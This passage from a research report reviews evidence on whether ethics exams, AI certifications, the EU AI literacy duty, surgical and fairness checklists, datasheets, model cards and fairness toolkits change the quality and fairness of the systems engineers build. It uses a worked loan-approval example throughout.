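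As an invented example, if 8 in 1,000 advisers who took the newer examination committed misconduct in a year, 6 in 1,000 who took the older one would. Detecting that difference would require observing about 27,000 advisers in each group for a year, by the sample-size formula used earlier for releases. Finance has enough people and records for this, and no AI company does. Both groups had studied some ethics, so the study estimates the effect of studying more ethics rather than the effect of studying any.

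The difference was similar for fraud, theft and deception, which every adviser knows are forbidden. Kowaleski and colleagues infer that the examination changed what advisers regarded as acceptable, as well as teaching them the rules. Alternatively, longer study of the rules may have made advisers more afraid of getting caught.

MIT Sloan's press release on the study (2019) reports that advisers who were least experienced or had no earlier misconduct responded most to the examination. Those who had already broken the rules, or had spent several years in the industry, responded least or not at all. The examination also had less effect at firms where misconduct was common. An AI company with a poor record has the most reason to buy training, but it might therefore get little from training that works elsewhere.

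Advisers who had passed the older version were also more likely to leave an employer during a scandal. At Wells Fargo, whose staff had opened millions of fake accounts to meet sales targets, they were the most likely to leave after the news broke in 2016. Some also seem to have left firms before the public knew of a scandal. Walsh reports in an MIT Sloan article, also called *Can ethics be taught?*, that advisers who had passed the older version were 6.5% more likely to leave a firm before a major scandal there. This seems to be a relative increase, which would mean about 107 departures for every 100 among otherwise similar advisers. A difference of that size can be detected across an industry but is too small for a single firm to notice.

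The two versions may have attracted different people, for instance if candidates who disliked ethics put off qualifying until there was less of it. Kowaleski and colleagues conclude that such selection doesn't fully explain the result. The pattern of responses partly supports this, because a general difference between earlier and later entrants should also have appeared among experienced advisers, and it hardly did. Still, everyone who passed the older version qualified before 2010, so no comparison can completely separate the effect of the examination from the effect of when people took it. Those who qualified just afterwards, for example, joined an industry recovering from a financial crisis.

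The study also didn't measure the quality of the advice. As Sutherland points out, the extra technical material may have led to better recommendations, so clients could have gained from those while losing in another way.

### How AI engineers differ from investment advisers

Advisers have a public record to protect, and the industry's regulator, FINRA, can end their careers. It does so even for misconduct in the examinations, according to InvestmentNews' *Finra bars would-be brokers for cheating on online qualification exams*. No database links machine-learning engineers to the faulty models they built, and nobody can bar them from building another. If the examination worked by making advisers careful of their reputations, a similar one for engineers would probably have less effect, though more of the effect might carry over if it worked by changing advisers' sense of what is acceptable.

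Responsibility is also harder to assign in machine learning. An adviser who forges a signature usually acts alone, but a product manager, a data scientist and a credit officer may all have contributed to an unfair loan model without breaking any rule. Avoiding forgery, like ignoring a phishing link, also takes no extra work.

A licence could make individual engineers more accountable, but software engineers seldom need one. Most American states exempt engineers who work on their employer's products. The ACM opposed licensing in 1999 as premature and unlikely to make software more reliable. The American council that writes engineering examinations introduced one for software in 2013, then announced in 2018 that it would withdraw the exam because only 81 people had taken it. Engineers had little reason to take it without a law reserving some of the work for licence holders.

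### Certificates for people who work on AI

AI credentials are voluntary. The International Association of Privacy Professionals has offered a certificate in AI governance since 2024, with a multiple-choice examination on law, risk and managing AI projects. In 2025, ISACA, an association of information-technology auditors, introduced an AI auditing credential for people who already hold an audit qualification. Both credentials mainly suit people who oversee engineers.

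Cloud companies certify people who are closer to the technical work. When Amazon Web Services (AWS) introduced its AI Practitioner examination in 2024, it gave 14% of the marks each to responsible AI and to security, compliance and governance. By comparison, the Series 66 still gave 50% to rules and ethics after the cut.

No published study appears to have compared the systems that certificate holders release with those that other engineers release. An employer can reasonably treat one of these certificates as evidence that an applicant knows the vocabulary and the main laws, but it is much weaker evidence that the applicant can find a fault in a loan model.

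### What an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate covers

Companies can certify their management of AI under ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard published in December 2023. It requires an organisation to assign responsibility for AI, assess its risks, document decisions, monitor performance and respond to problems. The organisation must also assess the impact of systems that could seriously affect people. A certificate usually lasts three years, with a smaller audit each year, according to *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks* (2026).

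Private firms, not the standards bodies, carry out the audits, and a separate standard from 2025 sets requirements for those firms. Anda Bologa of CEPA, a think tank, lists AWS, Google Cloud, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and IBM among the companies that hold the certificate, and argues that it is becoming AI's first global trust mark.

A certificate means that an auditor found a documented process for identifying and treating risks. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) explains that it doesn't mean any particular system is safe, lawful or fair. The standard also leaves the organisation, its contracts and the law to define how much risk is acceptable. A lender could therefore measure a gap in approvals between two groups, record it, accept it under its own procedure, and still pass the audit.

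Buyers should check which products a certificate covers. The certificate AWS announced in November 2024 covered four services, including Amazon Bedrock, which gives customers access to AI models. A year later, its first follow-up audit ended "with no findings", meaning the auditor found no departure from the standard, but the models themselves could still have serious faults.

There doesn't seem to be any evidence yet that certification changes products. *LAAF* (2026), which proposes a way to assign responsibility for applications built on language models, calls the evidence on adoption thin because accredited certification began only in 2024 and 2025. *CORTEX* (2025), a proposal for scoring AI risks, cites one study in logistics and another in clinical settings that found gains in resilience, reputation and customer trust. Reputation and trust can rise when a company is certified, whether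 or not its software has improved.

### Evidence from older management standards

Researchers have had much longer to study similar standards in other fields. According to Global STD's *ISO Survey 2024* (2025), organisations hold about 1.47 million certificates for the quality standard ISO 9001 and about 540,000 for the workplace safety standard ISO 45001. Both standards, like ISO/IEC 42001, govern how an organisation works rather than what it produces.

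The most encouraging study concerns OHSAS 18001, the predecessor of ISO 45001. *Do safety management system standards indicate safer operations?* (Viswanathan, Johnson and Toffel, 2024) combined certification records from 1995 to 2016 with official injury data for American workplaces. Workplaces that sought certification already had fewer injuries than comparable ones, so a simple comparison would have overstated the standard's effect. The study therefore matched certified workplaces with others that had looked about equally likely to seek certification, and compared how injuries changed in each group. It estimates that certification reduced injuries and illnesses by 20%.

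A fall in injuries is the closest factory equivalent to a change in what engineers ship, and the randomised trials of safety training described earlier did not establish one. A management system may achieve more than a course because it can also change equipment, inspections and who is responsible for a hazard. But matching can account only for differences that researchers can observe. A new manager who cares about safety might seek the certificate and also replace a dangerous machine, and the certificate's estimated effect would then include the effect of replacing the machine.

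A survey of 5,147 Spanish firms gives less reason for confidence. Heras-Saizarbitoria, Boiral and colleagues (2019), in *OHSAS 18001 certification and work accidents*, report these averages:

| Accidents per 1,000 employees | Certified firms | Other firms |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | 54.3 | 62.4 |
| Serious | 0.80 | 1.27 |
| Fatal | 0.59 | 0.05 |

Only the difference in deaths was statistically significant, and certified firms did worse. The certificate almost certainly didn't cause the additional deaths. Firms in dangerous industries were more likely to hold one, and a survey at a single point in time can't separate the effect of the standard from the danger of the industry. This also explains how certified workplaces could look safer than average in the American study, which compared them with similar workplaces, but more dangerous in the Spanish study, which compared firms across the whole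 economy.

*Quality Management and Job Quality* (Levine and Toffel, 2010) followed nearly 1,000 Californian companies to study the effects of ISO 9001 certification. Companies that adopted the standard grew faster, and their injury rates fell slightly, but their total injury costs did not fall. Certification can evidently help a business without making its workers much safer.

Some of the variation comes from symbolic compliance, which means adopting the visible form of a rule without changing the work. Boiral (2007) studied nine organisations certified to ISO 14001, the environmental standard, and found a gap between what managers said about the system and what people did. Christmann and Taylor (2005), in *Firm Self-Regulation Through International Certifiable Standards*, found that certified firms in China chose how fully to comply based partly on what customers wanted, how closely customers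 monitored them and what penalties they expected.

If AI companies behave in the same way, customers will influence how much a certificate is worth. A bank buying a scoring model could ask the supplier for the latest test results by group and an example of a release that the management system delayed. A supplier with only the certificate will struggle to provide either.

### The European duty to train

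From 2 February 2025, Article 4 of the European Union's AI Act required providers and deployers of AI systems to take measures to ensure, as far as they could, that their staff had sufficient "AI literacy". Providers develop AI systems, and deployers use them in their work. AI literacy means the skills and knowledge that people need to use AI in an informed way and to recognise its risks.

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a package of amendments, the Digital Omnibus, that would have replaced this duty on companies with a task for the Commission and national governments (Digital Watch, *AI Act strengthens training rules despite 2025 Digital Omnibus reforms*). But the European Parliament's amendments of March 2026 kept an explicit obligation on companies, according to IPN's summary of the vote.

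The final law, the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), is a compromise. Since 27 July 2026, companies have had to "take measures to support the development of AI literacy" among staff and others who operate AI on their behalf. The measures must take account of these operators' knowledge and experience, and of the people on whom the company will use the system. Companies need not guarantee any particular level of literacy in any individual. The law's stated reason is that the stricter duty didn't suit every company and burdened smaller ones in particular.

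In late 2026, the duty still binds every provider and deployer, but a company can meet it even if some of its staff learn nothing. National authorities have been able to ask for evidence since 2 August, according to the Spanish site TIC's en la Web, which advises companies to keep records of what they did. Muñoz-Gallego (2026), in *Artículo 4 del Reglamento Europeo de Inteligencia Artificial*, notes that no course or certificate guarantees compliance on its own. Companies are therefore free to design useful training, such as a session on their own loan model, or to buy the cheapest online module and file the completion records.

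No study seems to have tested whether Article 4 has changed any released system. Such a study would be difficult because the duty began on the same day throughout the European Union, so no member state can serve as a comparison.

Other parts of the Digital Omnibus may matter more to an engineer working on a loan model. The AI Act treats credit scoring of individuals as high-risk and will require providers to examine their data for bias. The amendments postponed the rules for such high-risk uses from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, according to the independent guide *Digital Omnibus on AI: what changed in the EU AI Act*. Until then, the AI Act requires a European lender to support its engineers' AI literacy but doesn't require it to run the bias test they learned about. Other laws against discrimination still apply.

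The same amendments made that test easier to run. Under a new Article 4a, companies may in exceptional cases process sensitive data, such as ethnicity, to detect and correct bias. They must show that other data wouldn't be enough, restrict access, and delete the data afterwards. This permission could help an engineer more than another course would if she already knows how to compare approval rates by ethnic group but her company's lawyers have refused to let her use the data.

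## Checklists and documentation forms

An engineer may earn a training certificate years before she builds a particular loan model, but she uses a checklist or form while building it. Researchers studying these tools in AI have mostly counted completed forms or asked people what they thought of them, whereas studies of surgical checklists have counted complications and deaths.

### Surgical checklists

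In 2008 the World Health Organization introduced a 19-item checklist for operations. The surgical team goes through it aloud before the anaesthetic, before the first cut and before the patient leaves the operating theatre. Team members introduce themselves, confirm who the patient is and where to operate, check that the patient has had antibiotics within the past hour, and confirm that no sponge or needle is missing.

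Haynes, Weiser and colleagues (2009), in *A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality*, tested the checklist in eight hospitals in eight countries. Urbach and colleagues (2014), in *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada*, studied 101 hospitals after the province began to make hospitals report publicly how often they used one. Both studies compared operations before and after the checklist arrived:

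| | Eight hospitals | Ontario |
|---|---|---|
| Operations before / after | 3,733 / 3,955 | 109,341 / 106,370 |
| Deaths before / after | 1.5% / 0.8% | 0.71% / 0.65% |
| Complications before / after | 11.0% / 7.0% | 3.86% / 3.82% |

Neither change in Ontario was statistically significant, and chance is unlikely to explain why the changes were so small. If the checklist had cut deaths there by nearly half, as in the eight hospitals, the rate would have fallen to about 0.38%, and a study of more than 200,000 operations would easily have detected that. The study could have missed a smaller benefit, since its 95% confidence interval runs from a 20% reduction in the odds of death to a 3% increase.

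Part of the explanation may be that each of the eight hospitals had a local researcher leading the project, support from managers, and staff who knew that someone was counting complications. Results were no better when an observer stood in the operating theatre, but teams without an observer still knew about the project. The Ontario study included hospitals that had not signed up for a trial.

Ontario's teams may also have used the checklist badly. The very high compliance figures came from the hospitals themselves, and a nurse can tick every box without anyone pausing to talk. Lucian Leape, a surgeon who studied patient safety, argued in an editorial, *The Checklist Conundrum* (2014), that teams probably got this result because they had not really used the checklist.

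The results for individual hospitals in the 2009 study by Haynes and colleagues suggest that a checklist can work in more than one way. At one hospital in a poorer country, the share of patients who received antibiotics at the right time rose from 30% to 96%, and surgical-site infections fell from 20.5% to 3.6%. This hospital treated about 9% of the patients but accounted for roughly a third of the overall fall in complications, although the fall was still significant without it. At a hospital in a rich country, teams were already carrying out all six tracked safety steps for 94% of patients. That figure didn't change, yet complications fell from 11.6% to 7.0%. The checklist also introduced briefings that the researchers couldn't measure, so better teamwork might explain this fall, but something unrelated to the checklist might also explain it.

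A randomised trial gives better evidence that the checklist itself helps. Haugen, Søfteland and colleagues (2015), in *Effect of the World Health Organization Checklist on Patient Outcomes*, used a staggered rollout, like the one described earlier, in five surgical specialties at two Norwegian hospitals. Complications fell from 19.9% of operations to 11.5% of those in which the team completed the whole checklist. That comparison may overstate the benefit, because teams may be more likely to skip the checklist when an operation is going badly. But the rate for all operations after the rollout, whether or not the team completed the checklist, was still only about 12.4%. Deaths fell from 1.6% to 1.0%, but that difference could be due to chance. Five specialties is also a very small number to randomise, and the doctors who recorded complications knew whether their department was using the checklist.

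Results from South Carolina's hospitals suggest that the way a checklist is introduced matters a lot. Hospitals there could join a voluntary twelve-part programme in which clinical and executive leaders introduced the checklist together, according to an abstract in *Proceedings from the 10th Annual Conference on the Science of Dissemination*. Medical News Today reports that between 2010 and 2013, deaths after surgery fell from 3.38% to 2.84% in the 14 hospitals that finished the programme and rose from 3.50% to 3.71% in the other 44. Had the 14 followed the same trend as the others, their rate would have risen to about 3.58%, so their actual rate was about a fifth lower than expected. Harvard's *South Carolina hospitals see major drop in post-surgical deaths* gives the reduction as 22%. However, hospitals that finish a demanding voluntary programme probably have managers who are improving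 other things too.

Reviews of the wider evidence are favourable but cautious. González Mariño (2024), in *Safety of surgery*, appraised three meta-analyses that associate the checklist with about a quarter fewer deaths, and rated confidence in all three as critically low. Most of the underlying studies were observational. *Postoperative Adverse Events Inconsistently Improved*, a review of 25 studies, includes a British one in which complications of orthopaedic operations fell from 8.5% to 7.6%, which could easily be chance. The checklist probably prevents some harm when teams use it properly, and much less when an authority only requires hospitals to report using it.

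AI teams using a checklist would start at a disadvantage to surgical teams, because nobody knows of a step that reliably makes a loan model fair. The surgical checklist only had to get people to give antibiotics at the right time, which earlier research had shown prevents infections.

### A fairness checklist and its answers

*Co-Designing Checklists to Understand Organizational Challenges and Opportunities around Fairness in AI* (2020) describes a checklist for AI teams that Madaio, Stark, Wortman Vaughan and Wallach designed at Microsoft Research. They developed it over several rounds with 48 practitioners from 12 companies, and it covers a product's life from the first idea to changes after launch. According to a summary in the *State of AI Ethics Report (Volume 6, February 2022)*, they recognised that a procedure alone can't resolve conflicts between values.

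The practitioners hoped a checklist would start discussions that otherwise wouldn't happen and would support the few people who already raised fairness on their own. They also feared colleagues would treat it as box-ticking, and a team under pressure to launch would get no extra time for the work.

The items below are simplified from that checklist, and the answers are invented for a lender's model:

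| Item | Thoughtful answer | Empty answer |
|---|---|---|
| Which groups could the system harm, and how? | Reliable borrowers from colleges with high default rates lose points because of other graduates. We expect this to affect Black and Hispanic applicants most. | None identified. The model doesn't use race. |
| Whose views did you seek outside the team? | Two debt advisers. Both said people with irregular wages misread our income question, so we reworded it. | We consulted relevant stakeholders. |
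| What will you do if the system misses its fairness target? | Among past borrowers who repaid, the model would reject 6% of men and 11% of women. Our limit is a 3-point gap. If retraining doesn't get us there by 1 March, the credit officer decides whether to delay. | We will continue to monitor fairness after launch. |

A reviewer can check the thoughtful answers by recalculating the gap or calling the debt advisers. The uninformative answers may all be true, and a reviewer who looks only for blank boxes would accept them.

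Madaio, Chen, Wallach and Wortman Vaughan (2024), in *Tinker, Tailor, Configure, Customize*, studied how 13 practitioners from seven organisations adapted the checklist to their products. Adapting it created extra work and led to negotiation over values, and it was not always clear who owned the process. It could also give practitioners a shared language for discussing fairness. If much of the benefit comes from this negotiation, a company that hands its teams a finished checklist will miss it. The study relied on practitioners' accounts and did not test whether their products became fairer. Three of the four researchers had designed the original checklist.

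### Engineers with and without a datasheet

*Datasheets for Datasets* (Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues, 2018) proposed datasheets partly to help practitioners choose suitable datasets and reduce unwanted bias. Boyd tested whether a datasheet helps engineers notice problems.

Boyd recruited 23 people who worked with machine learning, eight of them students. They had about 25 minutes to plan a system for a jewellery chain that wanted its cameras to recognise repeat thieves and suspicious behaviour. Everyone received 171 photographs to consider as training data. Boyd had chosen the photographs so that about 89% appeared to show white people and 71% men. Eleven of the 23, chosen at random, also received a datasheet, and 10 of them read at least some of it.

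Seven of the 11 engineers with a datasheet raised an ethical issue while they worked, compared with four of the 12 without one. Boyd's "earlier" refers to this difference, since most of those who didn't raise an issue while working mentioned one in the interview afterwards. The result is weak evidence because the sample is so small. If datasheets made no difference, a gap at least this large would still occur about 22% of the time (Fisher's exact test). The datasheet also stated that the source of the photographs was heavily male and white, so some engineers could read about the problem instead of discovering it.

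By the end of the interview, everyone had named an ethical issue except one engineer, who had received a datasheet but not opened it. Five of the 12 without a datasheet named their first issue only when Boyd asked whether they had noticed any ethical or legal problems. Most of these engineers evidently knew enough to recognize a problem, but nothing had prompted them to look for one. A direct question might therefore achieve much of what a long document does. Boyd suspects that people asked the same question at every meeting would learn to answer "no" out of habit, and suggests asking at irregular intervals.

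Engineers reacted differently to datasheets. One skimmed most of the document and joked about not caring, but said "I'm starting to feel uncomfortable" after reading that nobody had analysed the effects on the people in the photographs. Another took the document's existence as a sign that someone had already discussed concerns about the data. This engineer still read it critically, but a busier one might have felt reassured and stopped reading.

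The experiment provides little evidence on whether noticing a problem led to a different decision. Four engineers considered looking for another dataset, and all four had a datasheet. That pattern is less likely to be chance (*p* ≈ .04), but Boyd could have compared many other decisions, and most participants discussed remedies only because they were asked about them in the interview. The one engineer who considered stopping the project had no datasheet.

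### What developers write on model cards

Hugging Face, a website where anyone can publish a model, encourages developers to add a model card. Liang, Rajani and colleagues (2024), in *What's documented in AI?*, examined all 74,970 models on the site in October 2022. Only 42.8% had a card, but those models received 90.5% of the downloads.

The researchers searched the 32,111 cards for each standard section:

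| Section | All cards | Cards of the 100 most downloaded models |
|---|---|---|
| Training | 74.3% | 81% |
| Limitations | 17.4% | 39% |
| Evaluation | 15.4% | 47% |
| Environmental impact | 2.0% | 9% |

Together, the two findings mean that only about 7% of all the models came with a section on limitations. Developers most often described how they had built the model, which they already knew. They often left out test results and weaknesses, which take work to find and may put users off. When they did report results, they tended to give one figure for the whole test set, which can hide a high error rate for one group. The share of cards with a limitations or evaluation section was also falling.

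The search only detected whether a section was there, so these figures don't measure the quality of the sections. Many of the models were probably hobby projects or experiments, so companies may document their products better.

Filling in part of a form automatically can raise completion rates. About 85% of the environmental sections came from software that trains a model and automatically fills in part of its card. A company could have its testing software add error rates for each group in the same way. Engineers would then have to delete an awkward result to leave it out, rather than simply not calculating it, though someone would still have to act on the results.

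Liang and colleagues also tested whether adding a detailed model card affects a model's downloads. A Hugging Face employee wrote cards for 42 popular models that had little or no documentation, spending about 40 minutes on each, and the team compared their downloads with those of 92 similar models. Downloads rose by 2.2% in the first batch of 26 models, about the same as in the comparison group. They rose by 29% in the second batch of 16, while the comparison group showed no significant change. The first batch's test overlapped with Thanksgiving, which may have hidden an effect, but the difference between the batches could also be due to chance.

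This experiment measured how many people downloaded the models, and the models stayed the same. An outsider wrote the cards after the developers had finished, so the developers had no chance to discover a fault while writing. If cards attract users, companies have a commercial reason to publish them and to make them flattering.

### Conference checklists and impact statements

Academic conferences can require researchers to fill in a form, because researchers want their papers accepted. NeurIPS, one of the largest machine-learning conferences, introduced a reproducibility checklist in 2019. It covered what others would need to repeat the work, such as the data, the code and the range of results across repeated runs.

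Pineau, Vincent-Lamarre and colleagues (2021), in *Improving Reproducibility in Machine Learning Research*, report that about 75% of accepted papers came with code in 2019, up from less than half the year before. Anyone can check whether code was published, unlike whether researchers kept a promise to consider fairness. But the conference also introduced a separate policy encouraging code submission in 2019, so the increase can't be credited to the checklist alone. Some checklist answers were also doubtful. For 36% of submissions, researchers answered that error bars, which show how uncertain a result is, did not apply to their work.

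In 2020, NeurIPS required every paper to include a statement of its broader impact, including possible harms. Ashurst, Hine and colleagues (2022) collected these statements in *AI Ethics Statements* and found that researchers differed in how much they engaged with the task and how willing they were to discuss harms. A year after introducing the requirement, the conference replaced the separate statement with questions about social impact in its checklist. Most researchers probably wrote the statement when the work was nearly finished, so it could do little to change that paper, though it might have influenced the next one.

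Language models make it easier both to check such forms and to fake them. At NeurIPS 2024, Goldberg and colleagues offered researchers an AI assistant that compared their checklist answers with a draft of their paper (*Usefulness of LLMs as an Author Checklist Assistant for Scientific Papers*). More than 70% of survey respondents found it useful, and a similar share said they would revise their paper or their answers. But Goldberg's team also found that invented justifications could improve the assistant's ratings. An engineer filling in a form about a loan model can also ask a language model for detailed answers, so a reviewer can no longer treat detail as a sign that someone has thought about the question.

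### Documents for frontier models

Companies that build the most capable models publish longer documents, often called system cards, with results from safety tests. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored companies on how much they disclose. The average fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. The index had added companies and changed some questions, so the fall doesn't prove that each company became more secretive. Companies disclosed least about their training data, the computing power they used and the effects of their models after release.

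These documents can also come too late to influence a release. Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available in March 2025 and published its model card weeks later, too late for outsiders to object before people began using the model. A California law that took effect in January 2026 requires developers of frontier models to publish a transparency report before or when they deploy a new one. A company can comply by publishing the report on launch day, after deciding to release the model. The tests behind the report may still influence that decision if managers see the results while they can delay the launch.

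### When a form changes a decision

A form is most likely to change a system if the team completes it while decisions about the system are still open. Surgeons pause for their checklist before the first cut, when they can still send for antibiotics. The team mentioned earlier filled in its templates after finishing the work, so it could decide only what to write in them. A lender should ask about the model's target and inputs before training it, and about error rates before announcing a launch date.

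The answer also needs a reader who can act on it. The surgical checklist requires people to speak to colleagues who can stop the operation. ING's risk team reads what developers write, so an honest entry can affect the outcome. A model card on Hugging Face doesn't need anyone's approval. Required reviews before release can provide such a reader if the reviewers can refuse approval.

Questions work better when they require a specific task. "Report the rejection rate for men and women who repaid" forces someone to run a test, whereas a team can answer "Have you considered fairness?" with a yes and do nothing. However, a team may stop looking for problems once it has answered the specific questions. Adding one open question, such as "What could go wrong that this form doesn't mention?", would partly make up for this. The form should also be short. Three of the engineers in Boyd's experiment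 exclaimed at the length of the datasheet and closed it, returning only when they had a question about the data.

A company can test its own form with little effort by adding a question about what the team changed as a result of completing it, then comparing a sample of the answers with the record of code changes. If 20 forms in a row led to no changes, either the models were already sound or the form isn't helping teams find faults. To tell which, the company could give several teams a practice model with a known gap between groups, have a random half use the form, and count how many teams in each half fix the gap.

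## Fairness toolkits

An engineer who is asked on a form for each group's rejection rate can calculate it with a fairness toolkit. IBM's AI Fairness 360 (AIF360) and Fairlearn are free toolkits for Python, the language in which most engineers build models, so an engineer can add a fairness test to an existing model with a few lines of code. Microsoft started Fairlearn in 2018, and an independent community has run it since 2021.

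### How a toolkit measures and reduces a gap

With *Fairlearn* (Weerts, Dudík and colleagues, 2023), the engineer supplies three lists: what happened to each person, what the model predicted, and which group each person belongs to. The software calculates a measure, such as an error rate, for each group and reports the difference or ratio between groups. AIF360, another toolkit, offers about 70 measures.

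If the gap is too large, the engineer can try to reduce it at one of three points:

- Before training, the engineer can change the data. Fairlearn can transform the inputs to remove their correlation with the group, and AIF360 can give some past borrowers more weight than others.
- During training, the engineer can add a constraint. The software then looks for the most accurate model whose rates of wrongful rejection differ between groups by no more than a set amount. Another method trains a second model to guess each person's group from the first model's predictions, and adjusts the first model until the guesses fail.
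- After training, the engineer can change the output. Fairlearn can set a separate approval threshold for each group, though an American lender couldn't lawfully do this by race.

Weerts and colleagues, who maintain Fairlearn, warn that nobody can fully "de-bias" a system or guarantee that it is fair. They add that practitioners should sometimes argue against releasing a system.

### A perfect model that fails a fairness test

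Suppose 100 people from group A and 100 from group B apply for a loan. In group A, 60 would repay, and in group B, 30 would. A perfect model approves exactly those 90 people. Everyone who would repay gets a loan, whichever group they belong to. But the model approves 60% of group A and only 30% of group B, so the approval ratio is

30% / 60% = 0.5.

A common threshold for this ratio is four-fifths, or 0.8, a rule of thumb from American guidelines on hiring. A model that never makes a mistake therefore fails the test. The lender can pass it by approving more people in group B or fewer in group A:

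| | Perfect model | 18 more approvals in B | 23 fewer approvals in A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approved in A / B | 60 / 30 | 60 / 48 | 37 / 30 |
| Approval ratio | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.81 |
| Good applicants approved in A / B | 100% / 100% | 100% / 100% | 62% / 100% |
| Approved applicants who repay in A / B | 100% / 100% | 100% / 63% | 100% / 100% |

The extra applicants approved in group B will all default, and those missing from group A's approvals would all have repaid.

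Das, Uddin and colleagues (2025), in *Applications and Challenges of Fairness APIs in Machine Learning Software*, divide measures that compare groups into three families. Write *Ŷ* for the model's decision, *Y* for what really happens and *G* for the group. The sign ⊥ means "is statistically independent of", and the bar means "given":

- Independence (*Ŷ* ⊥ *G*) requires the same approval rate in each group.
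- Separation (*Ŷ* ⊥ *G* | *Y*) requires the same approval rate among those who would repay in each group, and the same rate among those who wouldn't.
- Sufficiency (*Y* ⊥ *G* | *Ŷ*) requires that approved people in each group repay equally often, and that rejected people would have too.

The perfect model satisfies separation and sufficiency but not independence. Better software can't remove the conflict. Suppose a model satisfies separation, approving a share *t* of the people who would repay and a share *f* of those who wouldn't, in both groups. For the approval rates to be equal as well,

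0.6*t* + 0.4*f* = 0.3*t* + 0.7*f*,

which is true only if *t* = *f*. Such a model approves future defaulters as often as people who would repay, so the lender might as well draw lots.

Someone therefore has to decide which measure matters, and the answer depends partly on why the groups differ. If fewer people in group B repay because the lender has charged them more interest for years, equal approval rates would be a reasonable demand, and a measure that takes repayment as given would hide the lender's part in the problem. If the difference has other causes, extra approvals may leave people with debts they can't pay. A real lender also never learns whether the people it rejected would have repaid, so it can only estimate some of these measures.

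An engineer can make this decision without noticing. AIF360's reweighing method gives each combination of group and outcome the weight

(group's share × outcome's share) / share of people with both.

If the 200 applicants were past borrowers, half would belong to group B, 45% would have repaid, and 15% would be people in group B who repaid. Each group B repayer gets a weight of 0.5 × 0.45 / 0.15 = 1.5, so the 30 of them count as 45. The 70 defaulters in group B count as 55. The same formula turns group A's 60 repayers and 40 defaulters into 45 and 55. The engineer then trains the model on data in which both groups repay equally often. These weights make the data less like the lender's records, whereas the regional weights in the mathematics example made the data more like the real population. Reweighting the loan data helps if the records reflect unfair treatment, but gives the model the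 wrong repayment rates if they don't.

Deleting the group column from the model's inputs would not close the gap. The perfect model's decisions depend only on whether a person would repay, so they would be the same without the column, and the ratio would stay at 0.5. If the engineer also deletes the column from the test records, the toolkit can no longer split people by group, and nobody can measure the gap.

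### What happened when practitioners tried the toolkits

In *The Landscape and Gaps in Open Source Fairness Toolkits* (2021), Michelle Seng Ah Lee and Jatinder Singh used focus groups, interviews and a survey to compare six toolkits with practitioners' needs. Practitioners wanted toolkits that fitted into the software they already used, and they often didn't understand important differences between fairness measures. The practitioners described their needs and past experience, but the researchers didn't watch them work.

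In *Exploring How Machine Learning Practitioners (Try To) Use Fairness Toolkits* (2022), Deng, Nagireddy and colleagues, including Lee and Singh, observed 11 practitioners who had encountered fairness problems at work but had never used a fairness toolkit. Each built a model to predict which pupils in Portuguese secondary schools needed extra tutoring. They then explored Fairlearn and AIF360 for about half an hour, thinking aloud, and tried one of them on their own model.

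Nine of the 11 participants identified sex as a sensitive column. Seven of them tried to make the model fair by removing or ignoring sensitive columns, and none of those seven considered whether other columns might reveal the same information. Most participants copied code from the toolkits' examples. Only one tried to reason through what a particular choice of measure or sensitive column would mean.

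The toolkits also affected what people chose to predict. Seven participants had planned to predict a number, such as a grade. Five of them switched to sorting pupils into categories, because the toolkits had more support and examples for that. In a real school, whether a pupil gets a tutor could then depend on a cut-off introduced to suit the software.

The same researchers' survey suggests that practitioners hurry at work too, not just in a one-hour session. Of the 24 who answered the question, 14 said they would look for the fastest available solution to a fairness problem. When asked why they might explore a toolkit, 32 of 39 chose learning about fairness concepts and terms. Fairlearn's maintainers have since added lessons and realistic examples to its user guide, but engineers can copy the code without reading the explanation.

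Knowing more measures can also give people more ways to excuse a model. In the study mentioned earlier, *Fairness Toolkits, a Checkbox Culture?* (2023) by Agathe Balayn and colleagues, practitioners ran every measure and then defended their models with the results. The lender in the example could report that it approves 100% of good applicants in both groups and leave out the approval ratio. The first measure might be the right one, but the lender should choose it before seeing the results and explain why. With some 70 measures available, a team that chooses afterwards will usually find one that makes its model look fair.

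### Habit and expected benefit

Voria, Lambiase and colleagues (2024), in *From Expectation to Habit*, asked what leads people to use fairness toolkits. They surveyed 181 people online, mostly in software jobs, and favoured those who already knew about the toolkits, so the survey can't show how common toolkits are. Only 14% of respondents were data analysts, data engineers or data scientists.

The researchers estimated how strongly various factors were linked to people's intention to use a toolkit and to how often they said they used one. A coefficient of 0.5 means that people one standard deviation higher on a factor were half a standard deviation higher on the outcome, with the other factors held constant. Expecting the toolkit to be useful had the strongest link with intention (0.47), followed by habit (0.32). Habit had by far the strongest link with reported use (0.54). The link between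 intention and reported use was much weaker (0.16), which suggests that people who intend to use a toolkit don't always do so.

The result for habit is less informative than it looks, because anyone who uses a toolkit often is likely to call it a habit. The researchers also surveyed people only once, so they couldn't tell whether the habit or the frequent use came first. The result for expected benefit is more useful to course designers. Showing engineers a case in which a toolkit found a real problem in a model like theirs may persuade more of them than saying the toolkit is easy to use, since ease of use had no significant link with intention.

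Employer support had no significant link with intention or use either. The 2026 review by Deng and colleagues, by contrast, cites Voria and colleagues for the finding that fairness testing has become habitual for some developers, especially where their organisations support it. The survey doesn't rule out a modest effect of support on use (0.09, *p* = .09). People with little support may also have given up on toolkits before the survey.

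### Wider use since 2023

Before 2022, the studies that Deng and colleagues reviewed consistently found that practitioners knew little about toolkits. Many participants had never heard of the tools being studied. Since 2023, practitioners in several studies have described adapting toolkits to their own systems and using them in their daily work, often to audit products. Some companies have built their own fairness tests. Practitioners say the toolkits save them from writing everything from scratch.

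These studies are good evidence that some companies now use fairness toolkits routinely, but they don't show how many do. Most of them rely on interviews, and some of the recent ones recruited people who specialise in AI fairness. Companies have created more jobs for these specialists, so researchers can now find toolkit users more easily, and toolkit use may appear to have grown faster than it has.

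Understanding of the toolkits has grown more slowly. Interview studies from 2021 to 2025 all found practitioners who wanted to use toolkits but couldn't explain the difference between common fairness measures. Engineers also had trouble explaining the results to managers, designers and compliance staff. A manager who hears only that a model "passed" can't tell whether the engineer measured approval rates or errors.

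### Looking for toolkits in code

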